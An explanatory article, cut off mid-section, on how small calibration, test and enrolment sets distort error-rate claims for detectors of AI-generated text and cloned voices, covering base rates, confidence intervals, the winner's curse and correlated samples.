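# How small reference sets distort claims about detecting AI-generated content

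## What does a detector's error rate mean, and where do small samples enter?

A detector of AI-generated content estimates whether a text, recording or video came from a person or a generative AI system. Universities run detectors on essays, journals and conferences run them on manuscripts, and companies that identify customers by voice run related programs on phone calls. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran a commercial detector on all the papers submitted to one track and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) before review, according to Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*.

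Sellers and researchers describe detectors by their error rates, such as the share of human essays they wrongly call AI-generated. Each rate is measured on a particular collection of essays, recordings or people, which may contain as few as a hundred essays or a few dozen speakers. How much a small collection matters depends on how the detector reaches a verdict and which collections of examples it needs to do so.

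### From score to verdict

A detector first computes a score for each item, usually a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the item looks more like AI output. Someone then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every item whose score reaches it. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an audit of four text detectors, write the two possible mistakes as probabilities, with *s* for the score and *τ* for the threshold:

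- false positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ*, given that a human wrote the text)
- miss rate = Pr(*s* < *τ*, given that an AI wrote it)

The true positive rate, the share of AI-generated items that the detector correctly flags, is one minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold *τ* never raises the false positive rate and never lowers the miss rate. Jabarian and Imas measured both rates as they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged two of 1,992 human passages at 0.1 and none at 0.5 or above, while its miss rate on text from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 0.45% to 1.6%. The false positive rate of OriginalityAI, a competitor, fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, while its miss rate on text from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rose from 30% to 42%. GPTZero's false positive rate stayed at 0.71% throughout, so the human passages it wrongly flagged must all have scored above 0.9.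 An open-source detector built on the language model RoBERTa still flagged 90% of the human passages at 0.9.

The number 0.9 therefore does not mean the same thing on every detector. Jabarian and Imas propose that a buyer first choose the highest tolerable false positive rate, which they call a policy cap, then set each detector's threshold to meet it and compare how much AI-generated text each one still catches.

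A score is also easy to misread as a probability. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that "98% AI-generated" might be a rescaled model score, a percentile within some collection, or the fraction of sentences that look machine-made. None of these is the chance that an AI wrote the essay. Schnell also explains why no threshold removes both kinds of error. The overlap between human and AI writing is the sum, over all possible texts, of the smaller of the two probabilities that a human or an AI would produce that text. If human and AI texts are equally common, the best possible detector has an average error of half the overlap, so a 10% overlap means an average error of at least 5%. A better algorithm can approach this minimum, but only different evidence, such as a longer text, can lower it.

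### Two questions, and two vocabularies of error

The detectors above address the general question of whether an AI made something. In its simplest form, speech deepfake detection is the same task, deciding whether a sample comes from a natural human speaker. King (2026) says in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that every such detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

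A reference-based detector answers a narrower question by comparing a new item with stored examples. The video detector in *CUPID* (2026) needs a small set of genuine videos of one person. It samples frames from these and from the suspect video, compares each suspect frame with each genuine one, and uses the highest similarity as the score. A fake should score low. The stored examples can also be machine-generated. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (Negroni, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) scores pairs of speech clips to determine whether the same generator produced both.

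People differ in how well they can tell whether a voice is synthetic and whose voice it resembles. In an experiment by Barrington and colleagues, cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), listeners judged a cloned voice and the real person's voice to be the same speaker in about 80% of trials, but correctly identified a recording as AI-generated about 60% of the time.

The error terms also differ. In a general detector, a positive result is an accusation, so a false positive harms an honest author. In a system that checks identity, a positive result is acceptance. The false accept rate is the share of non-matching items that the system wrongly accepts as matching an enrolled reference. A false accept lets in the wrong voice, so it is closer to a detector's miss than to its false positive. The error that harms an honest customer is a false reject. This assumes that the customer claims to be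 enrolled. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* describes the opposite case, in which someone truthfully claims not to be in a database and is rejected because of a false match.

A false accept rate also means little unless the reader knows what kind of non-matching items the testers used. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of an industry body that certifies login technology, keep a separate rate for impostor attacks and note that ordinary comparisons between different people do not accurately model what happens when impostors are present. For example, if a voice login rejects all 900 strangers speaking normally but accepts 50 of 100 cloned voices of enrolled customers, its combined false accept rate is 5%, while its rate for clones is 50%. Research on clone-resistant speaker verification also makes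 this distinction. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) treats the real customer, another real person and a fake as three classes, with separate penalties for accepting the wrong person and accepting the fake. *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026) uses a combined measure alongside one that weights strangers and clones separately.

### Three sets that can be too small

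Suppose a university buys a text detector and wants to choose its own threshold. It collects 100 essays written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it can be fairly sure students wrote them. It runs the detector on these essays and sets the threshold so that only one is flagged, which gives a measured false positive rate of 1%. It then runs the detector on 100 other old essays with the same threshold and counts the flags.

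The essays used to set the threshold are the calibration set, and they must be different from the essays used to measure the detector's errors, which are the test set. One in 100 calibration essays crosses the threshold because the university set it to produce that rate, so the rate is not a finding about the detector. Published audits sometimes use the same texts for both purposes. For their headline results, Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they report errors on, which, as they say, lets every detector perform at its best. The thresholds chosen for Pangram ranged from 0.002 on restaurant reviews to 1.0 on novels. The paper's results at fixed thresholds do not give detectors this advantage.

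Suppose the university also keeps three essays that each student wrote under supervision, and compares new work with them. These essays are enrolled samples, meaning genuine items from one person, or known items from one generator, that a detector compares with something new. If all three are lab reports, a poetry essay that the student honestly wrote will look unlike their work. Having thousands of students does not help, because each student still has only three samples. The term "reference set" covers all three collections.

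A small calibration set changes what the detector does, since one odd essay among the 100 can raise or lower the threshold for everyone who submits afterwards. A small test set doesn't change the detector, but it makes the university's estimate of its error rate less reliable. Too few enrolled samples make the errors uneven across students, because one student gets a good comparison and another a poor one.

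Well-resourced studies use far larger sets. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their detectors on abstracts from 3,164 scientific papers, set the thresholds on abstracts from a separate pool of 30,925, and measured false positives on another 791. With a 1% target, the detector they trained on all 23 AI models in the study flagged 0.8% of the human abstracts in the test set. *IdeaLens* (2026) sets its detector's threshold using 80,000 human documents and requires at least 25 expected false positives for any threshold. At a 1% target, that rule requires 2,500 human documents. The university's 100 human documents would support no target stricter than 25% under the same rule.

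A reference set needs to be representative as well as large, because a thousand essays of the wrong kind can mislead a university as badly as a hundred of the right kind. A detector's false positives depend on the kind of human writing it is run on, and its misses depend on the generator, so *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measures the two on different data. Thresholds that gave a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text gave higher rates on real web pages.

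### What a rate means for a flagged essay

A false positive rate of 1% means that the detector flags one in every 100 human-written essays. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of AI-written essays among the essays tested, so it need not be 99%.

Suppose the university screens 10,000 essays, 5% of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays. The detector flags 450 of the 500 AI-written essays. How many of the 9,500 human-written essays it also flags depends on its false positive rate.

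| False positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Accuracy over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 450 | about 10 | 2% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% | 98.6% |
| 3% | 450 | 285 | 39% | 96.7% |

If *p* is the base rate of AI writing, *f* the false positive rate and *t* the true positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pt*]. When AI writing is rare, even a tiny *f* can produce many wrong flags because it applies to so many human-written documents. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reports a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) find that figure much less reassuring across millions of submissions. In the university's case, a rate below 1% means that up to 17% of flags could be wrong.

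The 5% is an assumption that matters a good deal. Schnell works through a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and AI essays. Only 16% of its flags are correct when 1% of essays are AI-written, but 95% are correct when half are. The *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, found that 12% of students put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. If those were shares of essays, the university's detector, with its 1% false positive rate, would have gone from 26% wrong flags to 8% in two years without any change to the software. The share of essays is presumably lower than the share of students. Isley, Gaebler and Goel's *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that 56% of the latest applicants to an American master's program had submitted at least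 one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written. Before ChatGPT, GPTZero had flagged almost none.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on the true positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram missed 6.5% of abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 80% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. If the university's detector caught only 20% of the AI essays and kept its 1% false positive rate, it would flag 100 AI essays and 95 human ones, so nearly half its flags would be wrong.

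If a student wrote an essay unaided, the risk of it being flagged is the false positive rate, 1 in 100 at 1%, however many other students use AI. The base rate matters to someone who must decide whether a flagged essay was AI-generated.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides most of this. In the table it falls from 99.4% to 96.7% while the share of flags that are wrong rises from 2% to 39%. A program that never flagged anything would score 95% on the same texts. Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of human and AI texts, and there the three detectors would score 95%, 94.5% and 93.5%, close enough for a buyer to treat them as interchangeable. Wheeler (2026) adds in the blog post *Pangram is good* that nobody can know a detector's accuracy on real writing, because that requires knowing how much of the writing is AI's. The two error rates can be measured without knowing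 this, provided there are enough examples of the right kind.

The university has 100 test essays. On average, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag one essay in every ten such tests, a detector at 1% would flag one per test, and a detector at 3% would flag three. In this test, a detector with 2% of its flags wrong and one with 39% wrong would differ by only about three essays. A measured rate therefore needs a confidence interval, a range of true rates compatible with the count.

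## What does it prove when a test finds no errors, or only a few?

Suppose the university's detector flags none of the 100 human-written test essays. Its measured false positive rate is 0%, but its true rate could be higher. A detector with a true rate of 1% has a 99% chance of not flagging each essay, so it would flag none of the 100 essays 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). That chance falls to 13% for a true rate of 2% and to 0.6% for a true rate of 5%. The result is therefore strong evidence against a 5% rate but only weak evidence against a 1% rate.

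### The highest rate that fits a clean test

Let *p* be the true error rate and *n* the number of test items, and assume that errors on different items are independent. The chance of a test with no errors is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

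(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 100 essays this gives 2.95%. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of operations. Iyer (2015), a statistician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applied it to fingerprint and other biometric matching. After ten trials without an error, the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%. Iyer considers the rule satisfactory from 30 trials up. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

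The same equation, solved for *n*, gives the number of trials that someone needs in order to support a claim about a detector.

| Claim to support, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Error rate below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

These are minimums, because a detector that meets the claim may still make an error during the test. A detector with a true rate of 0.5%, half what its seller claims, would have only a 22% chance of checking 299 human essays without a false flag.

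The university's 100 clean essays support a claim that the false positive rate is at most about 3%, but no lower limit. When the university screens its 10,000 essays, it could make anywhere from a handful of false accusations to about 280.

The 2.95% is an upper limit, and a planner who treats it as an estimate will overstate the error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. It recommends expressing what is already known about the rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updating it with the data. The choice of prior matters a good deal when there are so few data. If the university starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its average estimate after the clean test is about 1%. If it starts from the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express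 ignorance that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, the average is about 0.5%. A larger test of the same detector on similar writing is a better starting point. For example, Pangram's clean result on 1,992 human passages in Jabarian and Imas's audit gives an upper limit of 0.15%.

A test with no errors is also evidence for one error rate over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this evidence by dividing the chance of a clean result at one rate by its chance at the other. Kaur writes about tests for harmful output from AI models, but the same calculation works for detectors. A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate is 2.5 times as likely as one with a 1% rate to flag none of 100 human-written essays, and 15 times as likely to flag none of 299. Rates that are closer together take more trials to separate. By Kaur's calculation, it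 takes 138 clean trials to favor 0.5% over 1% by a factor of two, and 458 to favor it by a factor of ten.

### The range around a small count

Once a test finds an error, the range of plausible rates has a lower end as well as an upper one. As Gan (2025) explains in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. The procedure in most introductory textbooks takes the observed rate *p̂* and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

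*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

With one error in 100 essays, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives an error rate between −1% and 3%. With no errors, it gives 0% and a margin of zero, as if 100 essays were enough to be certain.

The formula fails near zero because it estimates the spread of possible results from the observed rate, so when chance makes that rate too low, the spread is also too narrow. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval contains the true rate. For a true rate of 0.5%, that share climbs with the size of the test to 94.5% at 591 items, then falls to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the upper end of the interval after one error is about 2.96/*n*, which falls just below 0.5% at 592 items. From that size on, the interval misses the true rate after one error as well as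 after none, and at 592 items those two outcomes together have a 20% chance.

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using the probability of each count directly, as the zero-error calculation did. Its upper end is the error rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. One error in 100 essays gives an interval of 0.03% to 5.4%. For a test with no errors, the upper end is about 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, because the interval allows 2.5% at each end while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and often much more, so Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative."

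The Wilson interval keeps the textbook idea of 1.96 standard errors but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate. A candidate *p* belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of it. Solving for *p*, with *x* errors and *z* = 1.96, gives

(*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± [*z*√*n*/(*n* + *z*²)] √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/(4*n*))

For one error in 100, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.2% to 5.4%. Brown and colleagues recommend this interval, or a very similar Bayesian one, for samples of 40 or fewer. Its coverage is close to 95% on average but dips to 84% when the true rate is about 0.18/*n*, because the lower end is too high after a single error. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals nearly agree at the upper end, which shows how bad a detector might be. For a claim such as "below 1%", Clopper–Pearson's guarantee of at least 95% coverage seems worth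 the small extra width.

A wide confidence interval can still show that two groups differ if the difference is large enough. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh text, reports Clopper–Pearson intervals for its two smallest groups, 85 and 75 texts from language models built for Kazakh. The detectors caught at least 96.8% of the text from global models, far outside the intervals for the Kazakh-built models.

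To measure an error rate with some precision, testers need enough errors as well as enough trials. Biometric testers use the rule of 30, which *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) credits to Doddington. With at least 30 errors, a tester can be 90% confident that the true rate lies within 30% of the observed one, so 30 errors in 3,000 trials give a range of 0.7% to 1.3%. The rule works because the standard deviation of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the expected count, here √30 or about 5.5. About 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations, which is 9 errors, or 30% of 30. Mansfield and Wayman give 11 errors as enough for a margin of 50%, and 260 for a margin of 10%. The 25 expected false positives that *IdeaLens* requires for any threshold correspond to a margin of about 33%.

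Iyer warns against reading the rule of 30 as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors turn up. The size of the test then depends on chance, so nobody knows in advance how many items to collect. Stopping at the 30th error also overstates the rate slightly, because the last item is always an error. The right use is to fix the size beforehand from the error rate the detector is supposed to have, which gives 3,000 trials for 1% and 30,000 for 0.1%. That is ten times what the rule of three requires, since measuring a rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. Both rules assume independent trials, and Mansfield and Wayman call them over-optimistic for biometric tests, where the same people supply many samples.

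### Epoch AI's test, with the ranges attached

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested three commercial text detectors: Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before ChatGPT. Five came from each of 99 authors, split evenly among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Three AI models produced 297 passages from short, plain prompts and another 297 in the style of the same authors. Epoch AI used each detector's classification at its default setting.

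Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%). Each detector missed at most two of the 297 plainly prompted AI passages, but between 30 and 53 of the 297 style imitations. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reported that Pangram and GPTZero "didn't produce a single false alarm" and called Originality.ai's rate troublingly high.

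The table gives a range for some of these results, using the one-sided 95% limit from the formula above for counts of zero and the Clopper–Pearson interval for other counts.

| Result | Count | Reported rate | True rates that fit the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages that Pangram flagged (the same for GPTZero) | 0 of 495 | 0% | up to 0.6% |
| The same, for any one genre | 0 of 165 | 0% | up to 1.8% |
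| Human passages that Originality.ai flagged | 19 of 495 | 4% | 2.3% to 5.9% |
| The same, for fiction only | 16 of 165 | 10% | 5.6% to 15.3% |
| Claude's fiction imitations that Pangram missed | 0 of 33 | 0% | up to 8.7% |
| Gemini's scientific imitations that Pangram missed | 16 of 33 | 48% | 31% to 66% |

The three zeros in the table support different claims. Over all 495 passages, Epoch AI's test is good evidence that Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flag fewer than 1% of passages like these, but a claim of 0.1% would need about 3,000 passages. Only 165 of the passages are scientific writing, which is too few to support even the 1% claim for a scientific journal. The zero for Claude's fiction rests on 33 passages, and a detector that misses one such passage in 12 could have produced it. The ranges for human passages should be somewhat wider because, as Epoch AI notes, five passages by one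 author are not fully independent.

The true rate behind the 48% could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, but it is still clearly higher than the 12% that Pangram missed among Claude's scientific imitations (4 of 33, with a range of 3% to 28%). Across all three models, Pangram missed 25 of 99 scientific imitations, or 25%, with a range of 17% to 35%.

Originality.ai's 4% false positive rate is an average over three genres, with 165 passages in each. Sixteen of the 19 false positives were fiction, two were blog posts and one was scientific. The range for blog posts, 0.1% to 4.3%, is entirely below the range for fiction, so the sample was large enough to show that this detector does worse on fiction. A magazine that receives short stories should expect a rate of about 10% rather than 4%.

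The test was too small to rank the two leading detectors. Pangram missed 30 imitations and GPTZero missed 32, and the uncertainty range for each miss rate runs from about 7% to about 15%.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which passages ended up in the test, and a scoring decision can move the error rate outside it. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a verdict of "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI, and Epoch AI counted that as a miss on AI text. Counting "Mixed" as a detection would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%, which is below the 95% interval of 6.9% to 14.1% around the original figure.

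Whether a limit of 1% or 2% is good enough depends on what someone wants to conclude. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, used Pangram to study the web pages that AI search engines cite, and Pangram classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. A false positive rate of 1.8%, the highest that fits Epoch AI's finding of no false positives in a single genre, would account for only a small part of that 16%, provided Pangram is as accurate on the cited pages as on Epoch AI's passages. If Pangram had classed only 1% of the pages as AI-generated, false positives at that rate could have accounted for all of them.

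### How often a mediocre detector passes

Statistical power is the probability that a test reveals an effect that exists. If the effect is that a detector makes errors at all, a test with *n* items has power 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the detector's true error rate. The chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Human texts in the test | Chance of a perfect score if the true false positive rate is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 3% |
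|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 97% | 72% | 37% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 300 | 74% | 5% | about 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 37% | about 0.004% | almost none |
| 3,000 | 5% | almost none | almost none |

If ten companies sell detectors with a true false positive rate of exactly 1%, and each company tests its own on 100 human texts, then on average about four detectors will score 0%, about four will score 1%, and two or three will score 2% or more. A buyer comparing the results will see excellent, good and poor products, even though all ten have the same true false positive rate.

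Comparing two detectors takes far more texts than finding out whether one of them makes errors. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) sets out the reasoning for AI agents. The expected difference must exceed the cutoff for statistical significance by enough standard errors that chance seldom pulls the observed difference back under it. For two error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, a guide for surgical researchers, gives the number needed in each group as

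*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal detectors, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which Gan describes as the usual choices in medical research. For rates of 1% and 2%, *p̄* is 0.015, the two terms in the bracket are 0.337 and 0.144, and their sum squared is 0.231. Dividing by 0.01² gives about 2,300 human texts for each detector. Comparing the detectors item by item on the same texts can reduce this number.

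The required sample size depends most on the difference between the two rates, because the formula divides by the square of that difference. Telling 1% from 5% takes about 285 texts per detector, while telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. The surgical guide's example, which compares repeat operations in 5% of one group of patients with 10% of another, needs 433 patients in each group.

With 500 human texts per detector, a test has only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference between false accusation rates of 1% and 2%. The other three times in four, the tester will report no significant difference, even though one detector makes twice as many false accusations as the other. Gan points out that such a result can mean either that there is no difference or that the study missed it, and that the statistics alone cannot show which.

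### Why the best scorer looks better than it is

Now suppose the university tests all ten of the identical detectors, each on its own 100 human-written essays, and buys the one with the lowest false positive rate. There is a 99% chance that at least one detector flags none of its essays. The university then expects no false accusations but gets about 95 among its 9,500 human-written essays. A measured rate is the true rate plus luck, so choosing the lowest of ten favors a detector that was lucky in testing, and that luck will not carry over to next term's essays.

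Choosing the best scorer can still be sensible when detectors differ. If five of the ten had a true rate of 0.1% and five had 2%, about seven in eight of the perfect scorers would be the better kind, so the university would usually buy a good detector. However, the true rate of the detector it bought would average about 0.3%, compared with 0% on the test.

Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on public rankings of AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models shared first place with 79.2%. The researchers drew thousands of smaller random samples from the 500 tasks, found the top model in each, and recorded how far its score in the sample exceeded its score on the full set. Scaled to 500 tasks, the average excess was 0.9 percentage points, so they adjusted the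 leaders' score to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

Xu and colleagues also checked the effect by ranking models on one half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top-ranked model's score was off by 2.38 points on average before their correction and 0.73 after it. When several models are about equally good, the exaggeration shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

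The same selection makes the worst result in a collection look worse than it is. Epoch AI reported 27 miss rates for style imitations, one for each combination of detector, genre and AI model, each based on 33 passages. The highest was Pangram's 48%. A repeat of the test would probably find a lower rate for that combination. The interval of 31% to 66% does not account for this, because the formula is only valid for results that weren't chosen for being extreme.

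A buyer can remove the exaggeration by retesting the chosen detector on texts that weren't used to choose it. If the university picks one of ten detectors using its first 100 essays and then runs that detector on 100 others, the luck that helped it win the first round won't inflate the second result. Even if the detector flags none of the second 100 essays, its false positive rate could still be nearly 3%. Supporting a claim of 1% would take 299 new essays with no flags.

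## Why can thousands of trials count as only a few dozen?

The figure of 299 clean essays holds only if each essay is a separate test of the detector. Suppose the university collects 300 essays from 30 students, ten from each. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero relies partly on how surprising a text's word choices are, so a student who writes plain, predictable prose may look machine-like in essay after essay. If the detector clears a student's first essay, it will probably clear the other nine, so they add little evidence. If none of the 30 students writes that way, all 300 essays come back clean, and the university learns almost nothing about the students most at risk of a false accusation.

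### What a repeated author is worth

Statisticians measure this tendency with the intraclass correlation, *r*. It is 0 when two essays by one student are no more likely to get the same verdict than two essays by different students, and 1 when all of a student's essays always get the same verdict. If each student supplies *m* essays, the variance of the measured false positive rate is larger than it would be for independent essays by a factor called the design effect:

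design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances between the items. Each essay therefore adds its own variance once, plus a fraction *r* of it for each of the *m* − 1 other essays by the same student. This multiplies the total variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of essays by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent essays that would carry as much information. At a correlation of 0.5, the university's design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so its 300 essays have an effective sample size of about 55, and a test with no errors supports an upper limit of about 5% on the error rate instead of 1%.

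Collecting more essays from the same students barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of students divided by *r*, which is 60 here. With a hundred essays per student, the university would have 3,000 essays but an effective sample size of about 59.

Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 authors, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 495. The table shows the recalculated 95% limit on their false positive rates for several correlations.

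| Correlation between one author's passages | Effective size of all 495 passages | Limit on the rate | Effective size of one genre (165 passages) | Limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | 0.6% | 165 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 354 | 0.8% | 118 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 165 | 1.8% | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 99 | 3.0% | 33 | 8.7% |

The detector flagged nothing, so the results can't show whether its errors would cluster by author, or which row is right. The correlation of 0.5 is therefore an assumption. The bottom row holds whatever the correlation, because a detector that flags 3% of passages must flag at least one passage by at least 3% of authors, and 99 authors with no flagged passages rule out a higher rate than that.

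The rows in between are approximate because the design effect describes the spread of a measured rate, not the chance of a test with no false flags. If flag rates vary across authors according to a beta distribution, a common model for such data, a correlation of 0.5 gives a limit of 1.3% instead of 1.8%. Even under this more favorable model, the data support the claim that both detectors wrongly flag fewer than 1% of such passages only if the correlation is below about 0.3.

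Epoch AI considers its miss rates free of this problem because each AI passage is a separate generation. That seems too optimistic for the style imitations, because three models imitated each author from the same five passages. If one model's imitations of an author get past a detector, the other two models' imitations may as well. A correlation of 0.5 among imitations of the same author would widen the range for Pangram's 10.1% miss rate to roughly 6% to 16%.

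### Ten thousand clips from twenty people

Voice studies often have far more samples per person. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents ArrayID, a system that decides whether a smart speaker is hearing a live person or a recording played through a loudspeaker. The study didn't test cloned voices. Twenty people spoke a set of 20 commands, many of them over several sessions, and the researchers replayed the recordings through 14 devices. This produced 10,241 genuine clips and 22,539 replayed ones. ArrayID wrongly rejected 40 of the genuine clips and accepted 13 of the replays, for an accuracy of 99.84%.

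The genuine clips average 512 per speaker. At a correlation of 0.5, all of them together would count as only about 40 independent clips. That correlation is again a guess, but this study contains some evidence about how much speakers differ. For the 99.84% result, the researchers trained ArrayID on half of the clips and tested it on the other half, so every speaker in the test was also in the training data. They then trained it on 19 speakers and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 20. Accuracy fell to 92.97%, an error rate about 44 times as high. For one speaker it dropped from 99.87% to 74.53%, while for 11 it stayed above 95%.

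If every speaker contributed equally, those figures imply a correlation of at least about 0.03 between clips from the same speaker. With some 1,640 clips per speaker, even that small correlation gives a design effect of about 50, so the 32,780 clips provide as much information as at most about 650 independent clips. For some questions, the number of clips hardly matters. An estimate of the share of new users who would get more than 95% accuracy rests on only 20 observations, one per speaker. Of these, 11 were successes, which gives a 95% interval of 32% to 77%.

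The 99.84% is a fair estimate for people who have given the system both genuine and replayed samples of their voice, as its designers intended, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would work for a household guest who hasn't.

### Resampling people instead of clips

Researchers who have the raw results can use the bootstrap instead of guessing a correlation. They draw a new data set at random from the old one, with replacement, recalculate the error rate, and repeat this many times to see how much the rate varies. Drawing whole speakers, with all their clips, preserves the dependence between clips from the same speaker, which an ordinary bootstrap ignores by drawing clips individually.

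In tests of speech-to-text software, *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) reports that resampling whole blocks of related utterances made the confidence intervals about 1.5 times wider on one data set and twice as wide on another. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the effective sizes of those data sets were less than half and about a quarter of their nominal sizes. Wu, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Data Dependency on Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, found that reusing the same speakers raises the standard error and makes the estimate of that error less stable.

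Resampling whole speakers is now standard practice in evaluating speech systems, according to *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026). In that study, each speaker also appeared in only one of the training, selection and test sets, which prevents the kind of gap that ArrayID showed between familiar and unfamiliar voices.

Resampling cannot make up for having too few people, though. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) warns that with few test speakers, intervals calculated from utterances mainly describe the utterances sampled. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) compared two versions of a speech recognizer on six speakers with an exact test, which calculates how often a difference this consistent would arise if each speaker were equally likely to favor either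 version. Six speakers allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of preference, and the two unanimous ones are the most extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Correcting for three hypotheses raised that minimum to 0.094, so no result could have been significant at the usual 0.05 level, however many clips the researchers recorded of each speaker.

*No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) had eight interviewees and found that resampling people gave a slightly narrower interval than resampling recordings. The paper cautions against treating the narrower interval as stronger evidence, because with so few people its ends depend heavily on who was in the sample.

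### How 25 people become 300 pairs

A laboratory testing a system that checks identity can get many trials from a few volunteers by comparing each person's new samples with everyone else's stored references. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can be paired with *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. So 25 people give 300 pairs and 245 people give 29,890.

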